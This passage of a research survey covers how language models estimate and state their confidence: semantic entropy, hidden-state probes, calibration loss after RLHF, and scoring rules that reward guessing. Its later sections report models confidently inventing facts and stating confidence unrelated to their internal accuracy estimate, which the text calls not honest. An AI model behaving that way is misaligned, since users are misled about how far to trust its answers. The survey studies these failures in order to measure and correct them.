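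Grouping sometimes went wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The groups can also depend on the order of the answers, because the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) criticise this all-or-nothing grouping and propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

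### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph makes many claims, and two versions of it rarely agree on all of them. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't help much either, because the new sentence may be about something else, such as the person's family instead of their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
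2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. The discrete method computes the semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

They tried this on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy identified the false claims better than a version of P(True), and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only once the system had rejected more than a fifth of the claims. The main source of errors was questions that missed the point of a claim. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it generates 18 new answers for every claim.

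In long texts, one fabrication can also make the next harder to detect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. The follow-on claims were also almost four times as common. Once a model has written a false claim, that claim becomes part of the context, and the next false claim may be a fairly predictable continuation.

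### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the method misses. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's main answer. They tested several detection methods separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied, using two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

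| Method | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the self-consistent errors, because they were selected for having no spread. The results for the other methods are more informative. P(True) and the probe also did worse on these errors but could still detect them to some extent.

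Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy may therefore catch a shrinking share of mistakes as models improve. A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models rarely make the same ones. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

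### Reducing the cost

Sampling 5 to 10 answers takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by training a linear probe to predict from the model's hidden states whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training the probe requires sampling but no reference answers, since the labels come from the model's own answers. Once trained, the probe needs only a single answer, or even the question alone.

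These probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when tested on datasets they had been trained on. On new datasets they did better, by 2 to 11 percentage points of AUROC on average, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden states encode its uncertainty more directly than whether an answer is true. But the probes predicted errors less well than semantic entropy computed from samples, and they require access to a model's internals.

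*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* still samples answers, but its Bayesian estimator draws more of them for harder questions. The estimator matched the earlier method with 53% as many samples overall.

### Did the lead hold on newer models?

Semantic entropy continued to outperform other training-free measures on short, free-form answers, at least for small models. Trained probes did better on long answers, and for reasoning models semantic entropy was no better than asking the model for a confidence level.

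For short answers, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared six measures on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For long answers, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) gave multiple-choice questions to seven reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its own measure combines stated confidence with how often the model's reasoning hedges ("maybe") rather than checks ("let me verify"). *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 features, including semantic entropy.

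| Test | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.725 (token probabilities) |
| *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral 7B | 0.712 | 0.656 (hidden states of several samples) |
| Obeso and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.90 (trained probe) |
| Pandey and colleagues, seven models | 0.741 | 0.790 (hedging and stated confidence) |
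| *BEACON* | 0.595 | 0.825 (31 features) |

The first two rows are for prompts without worked examples. With five examples in the prompt, token probabilities narrowly beat semantic entropy on Llama, 0.784 to 0.773. *The Illusion of Progress* also found that simple measures based on answer length could do as well as semantic entropy. It mainly criticised the many studies that had marked answers by word overlap with a reference answer, which often disagrees with human judgement. When a language model did the marking instead, several measures looked much worse, but semantic entropy changed relatively little. Kuhn and colleagues had used word overlap, while Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 for their main results.

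The probe's advantage on long answers seems to depend on expensive labels. To create its training data, Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label each name, date or citation in a set of texts as supported or not. A human agreed with 84% of the 50 labels checked. Probes trained only on short answers did worse on long ones.

In the test of reasoning models, stated confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.745, slightly above semantic entropy, and took about a tenth of the computation. The multiple-choice format put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because fixed options leave few rewordings to group. When Pandey and colleagues used the scores to decide which questions a model should decline, semantic entropy tied with their own measure at 0.899.

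### From ranking answers to calibrated confidence

These AUROC figures measure how well semantic entropy ranks answers. An entropy of 0.33 is not a probability of being right, so it can't be calibrated in the usual sense. The share of sampled answers in the largest group can be. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this measure and found that base models from several families, with up to 70 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models were no longer well calibrated after post-training with reinforcement learning, or when they reasoned step by step before answering.

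Their explanation takes the argument that training removes easily corrected overconfidence in tokens and applies it to meanings. To become less confident in one meaning, a base model has to lower the probability of every wording of it. It can do this only if it can estimate, before writing the first word, which meaning its answer is likely to have. That is harder when the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't yet written.

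### Do models know what they don't know?

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that language models are even better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but that the models don't know they have this ability.

Their results show that a model's answers can contain information about its errors that is missing from its judgments of those answers. On the biographies, comparing GPT-4's repeated answers revealed more false claims than asking it directly. But this gap depends on the model. P(True) improved with model size in their tests, and stated confidence matched semantic entropy in the 2026 test of reasoning models.

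As with P(IK), it is unclear how much of the signal reflects self-knowledge and how much reflects the general difficulty of the question. Farquhar and colleagues did not test for this, but the rewording experiment of Bao and colleagues suggests that difficulty contributes to it.

Sampling many answers from a model shows how much they vary, but not whether the model has any estimate of its own uncertainty. The probes of Kossen and colleagues are better evidence that it does, because they predicted high or low semantic entropy from the model's hidden states before it had written a word. When Llama 2 7B was given a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had included no questions with passages.

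Some information about how much a model's answers will vary is present inside the model when it starts to answer, but the answer itself doesn't necessarily express it. In these experiments, a separate program computed the uncertainty from many samples or read it from the hidden states, and a user who saw only one answer would not have known about it. A developer can use such a program to add a warning or block the answer.

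## 2023 to 2026: How post-training and test scoring affect confidence

Kadavath and colleagues had found that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but most people use models that have gone through post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the calibration of GPT-4's base and post-trained versions on part of the MMLU exam set. The base version was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.007. The post-trained version had an ECE of 0.074, about ten times as large.

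Confidence here means the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the answer letters A, B, C and D. OpenAI didn't ask GPT-4 how sure it was, so the result doesn't directly concern verbalized confidence. GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after post-training on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, and post-training made it much better on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Post-training therefore improved truthfulness but damaged calibration, and Kadavath and colleagues had counted both as parts of honesty.

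### How reinforcement learning inflates confidence

Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2022, in a brief experiment on RLHF versions of their own models. They weren't surprised, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. If one answer earns more than another, training can raise its probability above the chance that it is right.

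Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration, and the same value worked on three different test sets. With two options, a model that gives one of them 95% ends up at

$$\frac{0.95^{1/2.5}}{0.95^{1/2.5} + 0.05^{1/2.5}} \approx 0.76$$

The same temperature adjustment lowers 99% to 86% and 60% to 54%. Because it doesn't change which option is ahead, its success suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the models' confidence without erasing the information behind it. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

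*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated OpenAI's comparison on six models whose base and post-trained versions are both public. It also separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which marks text as the user's or the assistant's. The table shows the results on MMLU, with the post-trained models' accuracy measured in the chat format.

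| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain text | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
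| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. Post-training added 0.13 to the expected calibration error (ECE) on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. The increase ranged from a doubling for Llama 3.1 70B to a nearly sevenfold rise for Gemma 3 4B, so its size probably depends on how each developer trains its models.

The preference models used in RLHF may be partly responsible for overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that these models tend to score confident responses higher regardless of correctness, which trains the language model to sound sure. Correcting the rewards for this bias lowered the ECE of models based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

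Further training can also reverse the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further to imitate example answers, using the same kind of penalty as pretraining. The resulting model had an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so it isn't clear that the improvement would extend to other questions.

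### Asking for confidence in words

If post-training distorts token probabilities, a user can instead ask the model how sure it is. In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, the confidence the models stated was usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

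This is only a partial remedy, because post-training affects verbalized confidence too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their models each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE of the stated percentages was 0.17 for the base model and 0.41 for the post-trained model in the chat format. These figures can't be fairly compared with the token probabilities in the table, which must add up to 100% across the four options. Separate ratings don't have to, so an overconfident model can rate several options highly.

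The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's. The models' stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when it was in the assistant's message. When they chose from a scale of "very low" to "very high" instead, the difference was equivalent to 27 points. Kadavath and colleagues had suggested that models struggle to judge their own mistakes because the mistakes seem plausible to them, but that can't explain why confidence differed when the answers were identical. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for confidence lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the model expressed its confidence.

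### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes hallucination partly to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines work this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The researchers argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests continue to reward guessing.

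They propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Ordinary scoring would give it an expected +0.6. At t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and answering is worth +0.2, so the same model should answer.

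A tester can vary the confidence threshold t and check whether the model abstains at the right times, without asking it for a probability. The paper calls this behavioral calibration. It recommends adding thresholds to established tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Some exams for people have long used similar penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

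The researchers acknowledge that their three categories are crude. The scoring treats a small slip and a dangerous falsehood alike, and it doesn't allow for partial answers or requests for clarification. The argument also doesn't fully explain overconfidence. Ordinary scoring rewards a model for answering instead of abstaining, but it ignores stated confidence, so a model gains nothing by claiming 95% confidence rather than 60%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers the broader explanation that developers train for what they measure, and they generally don't measure calibration. This fits the results for GPT-4 and the six public models, but it is an argument about incentives. A direct test would train otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules and compare how often they hallucinate.

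### Why a calibrated base model still hallucinates

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also explains why base models make up facts. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

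Writers who mention a birthday usually state the date, and a base model learns to do the same, even for people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. The model might be perfectly calibrated, giving each day of the year a probability of 1/365. But when it generates text it has to pick one, so the reader sees a definite date with no sign of the model's uncertainty.

The paper derives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Alan Turing had shown that the share of observations seen only once estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. A high singleton rate therefore means that there are probably many facts the model has never seen. With at least 99% probability, the error rate of a base model satisfies

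$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second and third terms subtract only about 0.01 in total. A model with δ = 0 would therefore get at least 19% wrong, even if its training data contained no errors.

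Hallucination is avoidable despite the bound. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but its δ would be large because its output wouldn't resemble its training text. Calibration in this sense means how closely a model matches text, and δ is a weaker measure than ECE because it uses only one probability threshold. An assistant that abstains when unsure has to depart from the text it learned from, so some change in post-training is desirable.

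### Putting confidence into the reward

A threshold only affects whether a model answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state their confidence by adding a Brier term to the reward, an approach that Lin and colleagues had suggested. With stated confidence p and outcome c (1 if correct, 0 if not), the reward is

$$c - (p - c)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence has a reward of −0.81, compared with −0.01 for one given with 10% confidence. If an answer has probability q of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q as its confidence, and the expected reward is then q². Since q² rises with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so it can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

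This works when a program can check whether an answer is correct, as in mathematics. It is harder to apply to open-ended requests, where developers have relied most on human preferences.

### How well recent models state their confidence

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They registered their analysis plan in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

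The average combines different results for hard and easy questions. On logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, accuracy was 58.6% and the models were overconfident. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, which were much easier, every model except Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It appears when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

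Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and gives the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables provide the true chance. The stated chance was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true chance was 92.0%.

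The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.031, and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.124. The chat group also included small and older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Across the study, Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them.

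*ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), covers some newer models. It has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, divided equally among spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and facts a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The table shows nine of the fifteen models and the one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question.

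| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
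| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Claude Opus improved with each version, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, did worse than the previous generation. Most of its stated confidence levels were either near 25% or above 80%. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

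On the unknowable questions, models tended to state 25% confidence, which is correct for a blind guess among four options. They can therefore report ignorance when a prompt asks for a probability, although they answered more than 25% of these questions correctly. Calibration also depends heavily on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE of all eleven models on LifeEval, 0.025, but its ECE in this study was 0.198. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

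Forecasting tests confidence on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. The tie is weak evidence about the calibration of any one model, because a good forecast also needs knowledge and combining ten systems can cancel out some of their individual errors.

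### An internal signal that the stated number can miss

A model may state poorly calibrated confidence because it lacks better information, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) looks for evidence of the second possibility in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Its three kinds of prompt asked a model to answer a question, to rate its confidence without answering, or to answer and rate its confidence.

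The researchers trained a linear probe on the answer-only prompts to predict how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. A second probe, trained on the confidence-only prompts, predicted the confidence number the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same, 0 if they were at right angles and −1 if they were opposite, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

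Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a usable estimate of its accuracy but bases its stated confidence on something else. The low similarity between the two probes' directions is not enough to establish this, because the probes were trained on different prompts, and two directions at right angles can still carry related information if the activations along them rise and fall together.

Miao and Ungar also compared the average difference in activations between high and low stated confidence with the average difference between high and low accuracy. These two directions had a similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. This is hard to reconcile with the good results on LifeEval of reasoning models, which also worked through each question before stating their confidence.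 The small size of the models Miao and Ungar studied, or their training, may explain the discrepancy.

Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction affects a model's stated confidence by adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it. On maths problems, this raised the average confidence of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 45% to 86% or lowered it to 18%. Directions taken from base models also worked on the post-trained versions. The researchers then used the first probe's estimate to decide how far to shift the stated confidence, which improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7.

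A model that has a good internal estimate of its accuracy but states an unrelated number misrepresents its internal state, so it isn't honest by Lin and colleagues' definition, even if nothing in its training taught it to deceive. However, the probe was trained on records of which answers were correct, so it may find information that the model itself never uses. The estimate may also largely reflect how hard a question is for any model, as P(IK) might. Miao and Ungar's correction makes the stated number more useful in either case, but an outside program has to read the estimate and adjust the number.
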